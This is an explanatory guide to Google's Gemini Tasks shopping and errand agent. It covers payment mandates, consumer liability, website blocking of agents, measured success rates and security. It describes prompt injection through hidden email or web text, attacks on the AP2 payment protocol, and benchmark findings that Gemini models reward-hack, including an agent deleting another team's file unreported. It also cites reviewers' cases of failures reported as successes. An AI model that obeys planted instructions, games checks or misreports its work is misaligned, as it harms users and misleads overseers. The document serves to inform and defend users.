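Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 in August. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. They identified 48 possible threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one design. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight and ways to reduce the risk. Version 0.2 already included protection against the reuse of old authorisations, a weakness earlier researchers had found in version 0.1.

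*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, a September 2026 paper, proposes a further defence, and its title describes the same basic problem. If hidden text leads Gemini to choose a poor charger and the user approves the purchase, every signature will still be correct.

Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly to these studies. However, their main point is already in AP2's documentation, which is based on the assumption that developers can't prevent planted instructions from misleading an AI model and that any agent could be an attacker. AP2 is therefore designed to limit the damage. If a shop or payment company enforces the $40 limit, an attacker might trick Gemini into buying a bad $39 charger but not a $400 one. Naming the acceptable charger models and shops in advance reduces the risk further.

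### Who bears the loss

A user who approves the wrong item will probably bear at least part of the loss. For purchases through Google Pay's Agentic checkout, Google tells customers to contact the merchant about wrong items, returns and late deliveries. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* makes the user responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. That page doesn't cover Tasks, but Google may take the same position there.

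No federal law gives US shoppers a general right to return something they bought online and no longer want, so the refund depends on the shop's policy. Most states also recognise contracts made by a person's software, even if the person didn't review what the software did. If the charger shop keeps the original $5.99 shipping fee and charges another $5.99 for the return, the mistake costs the user $11.98 even after a refund for the charger.

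The law on unauthorised charges is less clear when Gemini exceeds its instructions. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a credit card customer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. But a charge counts as unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the customer got no benefit from it. A user who told Gemini to buy a charger for up to $40 gave it some authority. If Gemini spent more, the user could argue that it had no authority to do so, while the bank could reply that the user asked for a charger and received one. Congress didn't write the law with AI agents in mind, so it's hard to predict who would win.

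Debit cards are riskier. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a customer's loss from a lost or stolen card to $50 if they report it within two business days of finding out, and to $500 after that. Customers who don't report unauthorised charges within 60 days of receiving a statement can lose more. Under federal guidance, customers are fully liable when they give their card to someone who spends more than agreed, unless they have told the bank that the person no longer has permission. If a court treated Gemini like that person, the user would have to pay the full $43.78.

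A credit card is safer than a debit card for purchases through an agent, because the user has a better chance of recovering the money if Gemini buys from a fake shop that sends nothing. Federal law lets credit card customers dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, generally within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. Debit card customers depend more on their bank and the card network's own rules.

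| Problem | Whom to contact first | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| User approved a black charger instead of a white one | Shop | Refund if the return policy allows it, perhaps without shipping |
| Gemini spent $43.78 despite a $40 cap | Shop, then the card issuer | Uncertain if the shop refuses a refund |
| Shop sent a different charger from the one in the order | Shop, then the card issuer | The shop should pay |
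| Fake shop took the money and sent nothing | Card issuer | Good chance of a refund on a credit card |
| Thief used the card | Card issuer | User owes $50 at most on a credit card |

*Google shops for you* (2026), a podcast episode from the consumer technology site Komando.com, also warns that banks may not cover a purchase when an agent goes wrong. AP2's specification doesn't determine who pays in such a dispute, but its signed records could help settle it in either side's favor. A signed $40 limit would support a user charged $43.78, while a signed order for a black charger would support the shop.

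Google hasn't said whether Tasks users can download these records. A user who is charged incorrectly should save the original request, the approval screen if still visible, the Wallet receipt and the shop's email before deleting the task thread.

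## Shopping and booking on websites

For most shops, hotels and restaurants, Gemini has to use the ordinary website. It opens the site in a browser, fills in the forms and, if necessary, signs in to the user's account. The site's owner can block it, and Amazon and United Airlines have both taken steps to keep outside AI agents off their sites.

### How Gemini works through a page

Gemini reads the page, chooses an action, carries it out and checks the result, then repeats the process. To book a restaurant table for 11 December, it might enter the date, then check that the page shows 11 December and not 12 November, since some sites put the month first. It then does the same for the time and the number of guests.

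An AI model can read a web page from a screenshot, the page's code, or both. A screenshot shows what a person would see, such as a greyed-out button, while the code gives the exact name of each field. Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, released to developers in October 2025, works from screenshots. The developer's software sends the model a screenshot of the page, and the model returns an action, such as a click or text to type. The software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot.

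Checking matters most after the final click. A message such as "Request received" may mean that the restaurant still has to accept the booking. If Gemini treats it as a confirmation, the user could have a dinner on their calendar without a reserved table.

### The local browser and the remote browser

Gemini can browse in the user's Chrome browser (the local browser) or in a browser on Google's computers (the remote browser). This comparison is based on Google's October instructions.

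| | Local browser | Remote browser |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins available | Every site where the user is signed in on Chrome, plus saved passwords if the user allows it | Sites the user signed in to during earlier remote sessions |
| User's device | A computer that stays awake with Chrome running | Can be off |
| At a login page | Gemini asks to use a Google sign-in or a saved password, or the user takes over | Gemini asks to use a Google sign-in if the site offers one; otherwise the task stops until the user takes over |
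| Where to delete sign-in data | Chrome's settings | Gemini's settings |

The remote browser keeps the user signed in with cookies, small files that websites store in a browser. Google saves these cookies for later sessions but may delete them automatically, which means the user has to sign in again.

If the user shuts the laptop during a local task, Gemini may continue in the remote browser. The remote browser doesn't have the laptop's sign-ins, so a booking that needs an account could get stuck at a login page. To leave such a task unattended, the user can sign in through the remote browser beforehand.

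Chrome shows a permission request before Gemini browses on a device for the first time. The user can turn off local browsing in Chrome's settings, under "AI Innovations" and then "Gemini in Chrome".

Disconnecting an app from Gemini may not stop Gemini from using that app's website. Google warned users of Gemini Agent, the earlier version, that the agent might act in Gmail or Google Docs through the browser even if they had disconnected those apps. The same could happen in Tasks, especially in a local browser where the user is already signed in to Gmail.

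### Three ways to sign in

Gemini first looks for a "Sign in with Google" button and asks the user to confirm before using it. Google then confirms the user's identity to the site, so the user doesn't need a separate password. If the user already has an account there under another email address, the site may create a second one without their loyalty points or past bookings.

In the local browser, Gemini can also sign in with a password saved in Google Password Manager. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the password manager helps it sign in without sharing the password with it, and the user can withdraw permission at any time. Gemini can still use the account once it has signed in, so this protects only the password.

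The user can also take over the browser, sign in and hand it back. This is the only option for a site with no Google sign-in and no saved password. It is probably also necessary when a site sends a one-time code to the user's phone.

The November release doesn't appear to have added any of these methods. Google's October instructions already included all three, and Mangalam (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* that saved passwords had worked since July. According to Rijo, the November release extended sign-in with stored passwords to free users.

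### A hotel booking and where it can stop

Suppose a user wants a hotel for a weekend in January:

> Book a room for two adults in Chicago from Friday 15 to Sunday 17 January, within a mile of Union Station. The total must be under $360, including taxes and fees, with free cancellation until the day before. Use my loyalty account if the hotel has one. If you can't get both nights, show me the closest alternatives and don't book anything.

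| Stage | What could stop Gemini | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the site | A test for bots, such as picking out pictures of traffic lights | Take over and complete the test |
| Choosing a room | The hotel has only Friday free | Choose one of the alternatives |
| Using the loyalty account | A login page or a one-time code | Take over and sign in, or book as a guest |
| Checkout | The price has gone above $360 | Raise the limit or ask for another hotel |
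| Final click | Gemini asks for approval or leaves the click to the user | Check the dates, total and cancellation terms, then approve or click |

Google's October help page doesn't mention bot tests. Since websites use them to keep programs out, the user should expect to complete them personally.

One interruption can cause another. If the room costs $149 a night and tax is 17%, two nights come to $348.66. If the user takes an hour to notice that Gemini is waiting at the login page, the rate may have risen to $159. Gemini would then have to stop again at checkout because the total would be $372.06.

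When Gemini shows an approval prompt, it finishes the task once the user approves. If it hands back the final click instead, the user has to open the browser and complete the booking. Android Authority described this second arrangement in July, saying the agent could prepare a booking and then return it to the user for final confirmation. Many booking sites hold a table or seat for only a few minutes, so it is best to start such a task when the user is free to respond.

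### How sites recognise and refuse agents

A website's owner can use a public file called robots.txt to tell bots to stay away. These bots include crawlers, which collect web pages, often for search engines or to train AI models. Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its file in August 2025, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025), and later added two bots from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. However, EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and that bots can ignore it.

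To enforce a ban, the owner has to recognise the agent. Browsers send each site a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser and can also name an AI agent. An agent's maker can leave its name out, so sites look for other evidence:

- an internet address that belongs to a data centre and not to a home or a mobile network;
- unusual browser settings;
- clicks that are too fast or too regular for a person;
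- a failed bot test.

A remote browser is easier for a website to recognise because it connects from a company's computers. In a local browser, Gemini uses the customer's own Chrome, cookies and home internet connection, so the site's owner may have only the pattern of clicks to identify it by, and risks blocking real customers by mistake.

### Amazon's block on Meta's Muse

Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, in September 2026. It had asked Meta to remove its site from the assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, 2026). Muse users who try to shop on Amazon now get a pop-up message that the agent isn't authorised (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026).

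Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' sign-in details and shopped without disclosing that it was an AI agent or that Meta ran it. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the AI couldn't directly access passwords, because Meta kept them in separate secure storage. Both statements could be true, though TechSpot sees a partial contradiction. Meta could store an Amazon password without giving the AI direct access to it, and Amazon may object to Meta holding the password at all.

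### United Airlines' restrictions

On 11 November, six days before Google made Tasks free, United Airlines announced in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) that it was "taking steps" to keep unauthorised personal AI agents off its website and app. It is also changing its booking and ticketing policies to stop agents from reaching United through travel agencies and comparison sites, so users can't count on getting around the policy by having Gemini book a United flight elsewhere.

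United gives three reasons. Customers who share their sign-in details may expose private information. An agent might make unwanted purchases, change an account or spend frequent-flyer miles. Automated actions could also break federal aviation rules, since passengers checking in must personally confirm that their bags contain no banned items.

The check-in rule is a good reason to require a person at that step, but it doesn't explain a ban on booking. An agent could hand the declaration back to the passenger, as Gemini already does with some login pages. The concerns about accounts and miles apply more broadly.

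### Whether these sites admit Gemini

United's policy covers Gemini unless United authorises it, although the policy does not mention any company by name. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot. Neither source reports that Gemini has been blocked, so it is unclear how well either company can enforce its policy against Tasks.

Google's own examples suggest that other companies let Gemini use their websites. In Woodward's errands, it signed in to an electricity company's website, bought a charger and ordered groceries through Instacart. These examples don't show whether the companies had agreed to this or just hadn't blocked it.

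If a site blocks Gemini, the user can still ask it to compare products or flights and list the best options, then place the order themselves. Keeping the dates, price limit and exact product name in the task thread saves the user from searching again.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main court case so far concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent. About a year before the lawsuit, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents on its site. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent.

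Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems while the case continued. She also ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order during Perplexity's appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

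The appeals court's decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's computer. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore decided that the customer accesses the site and that the agent is a tool.

Perplexity had compared its agent to a browser that fills in a saved address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than an ordinary browser. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges didn't choose between these descriptions. They held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't amount to entering Amazon's servers.

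That reasoning matters for Gemini's two browsers, because the local one contacts the shop from the user's computer, as Comet does, while the remote one contacts it from Google's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents which don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. Meta says it also runs Muse on its own cloud computers, so the decision may not help Meta much either.

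Amazon had argued that the agent might not choose the best product or price for a customer, but the judges found this evidence of harm weak. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, but the case continues in the lower court.

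The decision doesn't require Amazon to allow agents. Amazon can still block them by technical means, as it did with Muse the following month, and forbid them in its terms of service. It could also bring other claims against Perplexity, such as breach of contract.

Users may carry some of the legal risk. McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, but the law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with that post, asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users. For someone buying a charger, a suspended account is probably a more realistic risk than a lawsuit.

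### Security, advertising and the customer

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to accept a shop's decision to refuse them. It compares agents to delivery and travel services that deal openly with the businesses they use. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity replies that an agent has the same permissions as the customer who sent it.

Security is a reasonable concern, because an agent that can sign in can also spend money, and a shop's fraud checks may have trouble telling it apart from a thief's program. These risks are a stronger argument for requiring agents to identify themselves than for refusing all agents that do.

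Amazon also has a financial reason to refuse them. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot. An agent told to find the cheapest suitable charger may ignore the sponsored products that a person would see. Perplexity says Amazon sued to protect its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more expensive products. Amazon hasn't given this as a reason.

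Amazon weakens its case for controlling which agents shop on its site by sending its own agent to other companies' shops. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes this experimental agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app.

Airlines worry about losing their direct relationship with customers. If AI agents choose the flights, airlines could lose influence over prices, extras such as seats and bags, and loyalty schemes, according to Aviation Week. It cites a warning that hotels made a similar mistake decades ago when they gave online travel agencies too much power.

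### How an agent can identify itself

Google says it is working with major websites and security providers to help the web adapt to personal assistants. Newsroom America, which reported the statement, does not name the partners or give any terms. Security companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai filter traffic for many websites, so if one of them recognised Gemini, many site owners could admit or block it with a single setting.

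An agent can identify itself in several ways, which differ mainly in how easily someone could fake them.

| Method | How the site checks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Reads the agent's name | Anyone can copy the name |
| Published internet addresses | Compares the visitor's address with the company's list | Doesn't work for a browser on the user's own computer |
| Signed requests | Checks a digital signature against the company's public key | Both sides need compatible software |

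Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, an agent's software signs each request with its company's secret key. The signature includes an expiry time, which limits how long a thief could reuse it. The site checks the signature, then applies its own rules. For example, a hotel might let a recognised agent search for rooms but allow only a person to redeem loyalty points. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies the same idea to shopping.

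A signed request proves which company runs the agent but not what the customer approved, which is the job of AP2's mandates.

Signing requests is simpler for a remote browser, because Google can keep the secret key on its own computers. If Google put the same key in every user's copy of Chrome, someone could extract it and impersonate Gemini, so each copy would need its own key or would have to send its requests to Google to be signed.

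An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block, so its maker has a reason not to identify it unless sites offer something in return. United's policy applies only to "unauthorized" agents, and PYMNTS reports that Amazon has signalled it may work with outside agents in future. Both companies could therefore admit Gemini later on terms they agree with Google.

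## How often Gemini finishes an errand

Google doesn't appear to have published a success rate for Tasks. In his post announcing the free release, quoted by Newsroom America, Woodward wrote that Google had tested Tasks extensively to reduce mistakes but "we haven't eliminated all of them". He asked users to report problems with a thumbs-down. Even if Google published those ratings, they would leave out mistakes that users didn't notice or report.

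Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, says that Hydrogen, the model behind the free version, was built for reliable agentic workflows and everyday tasks. This describes Google's aim for the model but doesn't tell users how often Gemini finishes an errand. The best outside evidence comes from a few reporters who tried the agent and from a safety benchmark that includes Hydrogen.

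### What counts as success

An errand succeeds only if Gemini gets the right result, stays within the user's limits and causes no unwanted side effects. The earlier request was for a Chicago hotel room for two nights in January, for less than $360 and with free cancellation. Gemini would fail if it booked a room for $372, however good the hotel, or if it booked a room that met the request but also signed the user up for a paid membership.

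| What happens | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Gemini books the right room for $348.66 after the user approves the order | Success |
| Gemini chooses the wrong weekend and books the right one after the user corrects it | Finished with help |
| Gemini fills in the form but leaves the final click to the user | Finished with help |
| Gemini gets stuck at a login page and says it couldn't book | Reported failure |
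| Gemini says the room is booked, but the rate is non-refundable | Failure presented as success |

Help here includes making the final click, since the user has to open the browser and do part of the work. It excludes approving a confirmation prompt, because Google built that pause into the process.

If Gemini reports that it failed to book a hotel room, the user loses time but knows they still need a room. If it presents a failure as a success, the user may not find out until they try to cancel and can't get a refund. Two agents could each complete 15 out of 20 errands, but a user could trust the one that admits its five failures much more than one that reports all 20 errands as done.

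### What reporters found

On 20 November, three days after the free release, Schwartz (2026), in *Google just made its AI agent free*, suggested five everyday jobs for Tasks after trying it for the technology site TechRadar. The same reporter had already tested the agent in Chrome when it was called Gemini Spark and required a subscription. TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI* describes three errands from that test:

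- **Buying a television.** Spark had to check four large US retailers, including Amazon and Walmart, for the best deal on a 65-inch set after any discount codes. It put a television in the cart and waited for approval.
- **Planning a day out for two adults and two toddlers.** It checked opening hours and travel times, wrote a schedule, found a restaurant and prepared to buy museum tickets.
- **Applying for a child's library card.** It filled in the form with saved details and stopped before submitting it.

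Schwartz mentions no errors and no human help beyond checking details and giving approval. That is a good result, but the article covers the preparation more fully than the outcome. It leaves out how long each errand took and whether the television was the cheapest of the four shops' offers. It's also unclear whether Spark reserved the restaurant table before or after asking for approval. If it reserved the table first, the errand would fail the strict test unless the user had already agreed to that.

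*Gemini's new AI agent is about as good as Google's demo* (Peters, 2026) gives more detail about mistakes. Peters tested Spark for The Verge in May, when only Ultra subscribers in the US could use it, and based the errands on Google's stage demonstration. The verdicts in this table use the strict definition and are sometimes harsher than Peters's own.

| Errand | What Spark did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
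| Draft an email to his wife with their average monthly grocery spending in 2026 | Found her address and the right spreadsheet, and wrote the draft, but included an unfinished month in the average | Doubtful |
| Help plan a block party | Drafted an email that mentioned a sign-up sheet that didn't exist, then made the sheet and added the link when Peters asked | Finished with help |
| Add a pink calendar event each month before his wife's birthday | Added the events on the correct days, in a shade called "flamingo" | Success |
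| Draft an email sending his family the first episode of a television series | Named the right episode but linked to a trailer, and left out his wife's address | Failure presented as success |
| Write a checklist for getting a toddler ready for preschool | Created the document | Success |

The grocery email impressed Peters most. Spark identified his wife without being given her name, found a spreadsheet that didn't have "budget" in its filename and ended the message with the couple's private sign-off. But he ran the test before the end of May, and Spark included that month's incomplete total in its average. For a hypothetical household that spent $800 a month from January to April and $500 so far in May, the average would be $740, which is $60 too low.

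Peters submitted the last three errands as a single request. Spark requested access to his contacts, which he refused, and finished about four minutes later. The refusal may have made it harder for Spark to find the right addresses for the family email. When he later asked Spark to share the checklist with his wife, it reported that it couldn't. This failure caused him little trouble because he could share the document himself.

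By this count, Spark clearly succeeded in two of the five errands without help, or three if the grocery average is acceptable. Peters could have done all five himself, though he says they would have taken longer. But he was constantly watching Spark or checking its notifications, which used up some of the time it saved.

In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) reports longer experience with the agent, using it to handle everyday Gmail replies, edit spreadsheets in Google Sheets, watch for expected emails and chase customer support staff. Singh says Google's own services worked "absolutely perfectly" but doesn't count the jobs or describe how they were checked.

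These accounts suggest that Gemini is more dependable when working with the user's own files and calendar than when finding something on the web or organising an event. They cover too few errands for us to be confident about that, and Google has changed the model since Peters's test, so the current version may make fewer of the same mistakes.

Peters and the Chrome test also couldn't cover phone calls, because Google added them only with the free release. The main public evidence on calls is still Woodward's minivan booking.

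### Gemini in phone apps

Singh mainly tested a different feature, which operates phone apps by tapping and scrolling as a person would. Google introduced it on the Pixel 11 and brought it to the Pixel 10 in more countries in November. Tasks mostly works through connected services, websites and phone calls, so results for one feature don't directly apply to the other.

Singh gave Gemini three errands. In Uber, it listed ride options to the airport and their prices, and confirmed that the prices didn't include a surcharge for high demand. It then added groceries to an order in Blinkit, an Indian delivery app, and repeated an old coffee order in Zomato, which delivers restaurant food. Singh was satisfied with all three results, but the two orders needed "a bit of back-and-forth". Gemini left the final payment to the user.

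By the strict definition, Gemini succeeded at the Uber errand and finished the other two with help. Singh kept watching the screen out of fascination, so even the Uber errand may not have saved any time.

### What benchmarks can add

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and scores the results by the same rules. Online-Mind2Web, released in 2025, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. One type of task is finding a product that meets several conditions. People can judge the results, but that is slow, so Online-Mind2Web also has an AI judge. It agreed with human judges about 85% of the time, so a small difference between two agents' scores may come from the judging.

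A benchmark of this kind also leaves out much of what makes a household errand difficult. Its tasks usually have a clear written goal, while a user may forget to mention the budget. The agent doesn't have to work out which of two email addresses belongs to the user's sister, wait on hold with a garage or find out a week later whether a restaurant kept the reservation. A high score would show that a model can navigate websites, but the success rate for Tasks could be higher or lower than that score.

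Judging is harder still when an agent takes a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) studies "reward hacking", in which an agent passes a task's checks while violating the task's intent. Human inspectors and AI judges can both miss it, so Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses software to detect whether the agent takes one. The benchmark's tasks are programming jobs, but ordinary errands have the same weakness. If a user asks Gemini to "get my inbox down to zero" and checks only that the inbox is empty, Gemini could pass by archiving unanswered messages.

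### How often Google's models cheat

The security company Gray Swan tested for this kind of cheating and included the model that runs the free version of Tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened on 1 December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated.

| Model | Where it fits | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Runs Tasks on free accounts | 18.6% |
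| Gemini 4 Neon | Available to Google AI Pro subscribers | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | An earlier fast model from Google | 62.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's model, the lowest score | 0.8% |

Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, but much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The relevant figure for a free user is 18.6%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test that used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and ran each version of a scenario five times. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

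A similar mistake could happen in Google Drive. Suppose a user asks Gemini to make room in a shared folder, and it deletes videos that the user's sister is still editing. Gemini could truthfully report that it had made room, and the storage meter would show more free space, but the errand would still be a failure because Gemini deleted videos she needed. The user might not learn of the deletion until she mentioned it.

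The 18.6% is not the share of errands that Tasks fails, because Gray Swan's benchmark isn't designed to count honest failures, such as misreading a date or getting stuck. The benchmark also doesn't measure Google's complete product, in which a confirmation prompt might stop a harmful step. Its scenarios may offer more opportunities to cheat than a typical restaurant booking.

The figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show how widely Hydrogen cheated. Hydrogen could have cheated occasionally in most scenarios, or in nearly every run of four or five scenarios and never in the rest. If the cheating was concentrated in a few kinds of job, a user who never assigns those jobs would have less to worry about.

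### Testing it on your own errands

A user can get a more relevant success rate by keeping a record of their own errands. It should start with jobs whose mistakes are easy to reverse, such as private calendar entries, restaurant research and email drafts. For each one, the user can do the following:

1. Before starting, write down the result that would count as success, the limits and anything that must not change.
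2. Note the time spent writing the request, answering questions and checking the result.
3. Check the result against something other than Gemini's summary, such as the restaurant's confirmation email or the original school notice.
4. Look for side effects, including extra calendar entries, changed files and messages to the wrong people.
5. Record the errand as a success, finished with help, a reported failure or a failure presented as success.

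Writing down the conditions for success first matters because users may be tempted to relax them afterwards. A user who wanted a table at 7 pm may decide that 8:15 is fine once Gemini has booked it, and record a success even though the booking didn't meet the original request.

The user can also borrow Efroni's idea and include a few errands with a known answer, such as finding a Monday table at a restaurant that is closed on Mondays. Gemini should report that the restaurant is closed. If it suggests Tuesday and explains why, that is still honest, but if it says it has arranged Monday, the user has found a false success without any harm done. It's better to run this test through a restaurant's website, because a call would waste the staff's time.

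Suppose that Gemini attempts 20 errands, completes 15, reports two failures and presents three other failures as successes. Its success rate is 75%. For deciding how carefully to check its work, it is more useful to know that three of the 18 errands it claimed to have finished, or one in six, had actually failed.

Twenty errands give only a rough estimate, because a few lucky or unlucky results can change it a lot. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of underlying success rates that fit the record reasonably well. The method used here is the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas for small samples. With a success share of p in n errands, its ends are:

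(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.75 and n = 20, the interval is 71% plus or minus about 18 percentage points, or about 53% to 89%. The user's record is therefore consistent with an agent that fails almost half the time or one that fails once in nine errands.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
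| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |

The top row matches the more generous count of Peters's five errands, so a short review can't establish how reliable the agent is, however carefully the reporter checks.

The interval is also valid only if the errands are similar and one result doesn't affect the next. Twenty entries from the same school newsletter are closer to one test repeated 20 times than to 20 different tests, and they are little guide to how well Gemini books hotels. It's best to keep separate counts for calendar work, websites, purchases and calls, and to restart them when Google changes the model.

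### When delegating saves time

An agent doesn't have to succeed every time to be useful. Suppose an errand takes 15 minutes by hand, while writing the request and checking the result take 3. If Gemini fails, the user spends another 5 minutes sorting out the problem and then 15 doing the errand personally. If Gemini succeeds in a share p of errands, the average time is:

3 + (1 − p) × (5 + 15) = 23 − 20p minutes

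Delegating saves time on average if Gemini succeeds in more than 40% of such errands, because the user then spends less than the 15 minutes an errand takes without Gemini. At a 75% success rate, the user spends an average of 8 minutes per errand and saves 7. The uncertainty from the 20-errand record doesn't change the decision, because delegating would save 2.6 minutes at a 53% success rate and 9.8 minutes at 89%.

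For other errands, the user can calculate the break-even rate by first adding the time for briefing and checking to the extra time a failure adds. The user then divides that total by the sum of the time the errand takes by hand and the same extra time.

| Errand | Time by hand | Briefing and checking | Extra time after a failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 40% |
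| Short errand | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 80% |
| User also watches Gemini for 4 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 minutes | 5 minutes | 60% |
| Long research job | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 23% |

Short errands are the least likely to be worth delegating. Adding one appointment by hand is faster than explaining it to Gemini, so delegating saves time only if Gemini can repeat the job every week from one set of instructions. Research that takes an hour is a much better candidate if the user can check the answer without repeating the work.

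Watching the agent work also raises the success rate a user needs to save time. Peters's three-part request took about four minutes, and a user who follows every step of a run that long needs a 60% success rate instead of 40%. Someone who doesn't trust the agent enough to look away may save little time even if it usually succeeds.

The calculation includes only the time the user spends on the errand. If Gemini takes 20 minutes while the user cooks dinner, those minutes don't count unless the errand is urgent.

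### Errors that cost more than time

The time calculation assumes that every failure takes up 20 minutes of the user's time, including doing the errand by hand, and that the 3 minutes of briefing and checking are enough to find every failure. Both assumptions are reasonable for a badly formatted shopping list, but not for a missed flight, a deleted file that the user can't recover or a private message sent to an employer.

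Suppose one errand in 50 ends in a $300 mistake, such as a non-refundable hotel room booked for the wrong weekend. That is an average loss of $6 per errand. At a 75% success rate, delegating saves 7 minutes per errand, which is worth $2.33 to someone who values their time at $20 an hour. On average, that user would lose $3.67 per errand. They would break even if the mistake happened about once in 129 errands.

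*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* covers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which the project Reward Hacking in the Wild collected from two discussion forums and from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The project rates the harm as negligible in 40.7% of the incidents, minor in 38.1%, significant in 17.1%, and severe or irreversible in 3.4%. Overeagerness was the most common category, with 43.4% of incidents, while 17.2% involved destructive actions.

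Users wrote these reports, the project hasn't verified them, and an AI model sorted them. They aren't specific to Gemini, and many come from programmers who give agents more control over their computers than Tasks has. People are also more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a correct calendar entry. The 3.4% is a share of complaints, not of errands, so the collection can't show how often severe errors happen.

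A user won't learn that from their own record either. After 20 errands without a costly mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the same 95% confidence level. The user would need about 385 errands in a row without the $300 mistake to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in 129 errands.

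## Guarding against mistakes, planted instructions and data leaks

Attackers deliberately cause some of an AI agent's harmful mistakes. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file to make an agent that reads it do something its user didn't ask for. Google warns that these instructions may be invisible to the user, and that they could lead Gemini to post private information on a public website or send the user's emails to an outside service.

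### Why reading a page can be dangerous

Suppose Maya's parent asks Gemini to summarise the school's emails. One of them contains a line in white text on a white background, asking any AI that reads it to finish with a poem about cheese. The parent can't see the line, but Gemini receives it as text along with the rest of the email and the parent's request, and has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only material to summarise. Developers train models to obey the user and not the email, which makes a model less likely to add the poem but doesn't rule it out.

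The poem is harmless, but the same mistake could be serious if the hidden line contained a different instruction. Adversa AI's *Gemini Agent Security Risks* describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent reads private data, processes content from strangers, and can communicate with the outside world. Tasks meets all three when a user connects Gmail and lets Gemini browse. Removing any one condition blocks this kind of theft.

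Data can also leak without an attacker. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that Gemini may make mistakes, such as unexpectedly making purchases or sharing data with third parties.

### What each protection can stop

Newsroom America reports that each account's tasks run in a dedicated, hardware-isolated virtual machine, and that Google also uses prompt-injection filters and Safe Browsing, its service for detecting dangerous websites. The restrictions on sites and tasks come from Google's October help page. Google doesn't list what each protection misses, so the limits in this table are inferred from how each one works.

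| Protection | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Malicious code reaching other users' data | Misuse of a mailbox or website that Gemini has permission to use |
| Injection filters | Planted instructions that resemble known attacks | New wording that the filters don't recognise |
| Safe Browsing | Visits to known scam and malware sites | Planted text in a customer review on a respectable site |
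| Restriction to relevant sites and actions | A hotel's page sending Gemini to the user's bank | A bad choice of room on the hotel's own site |
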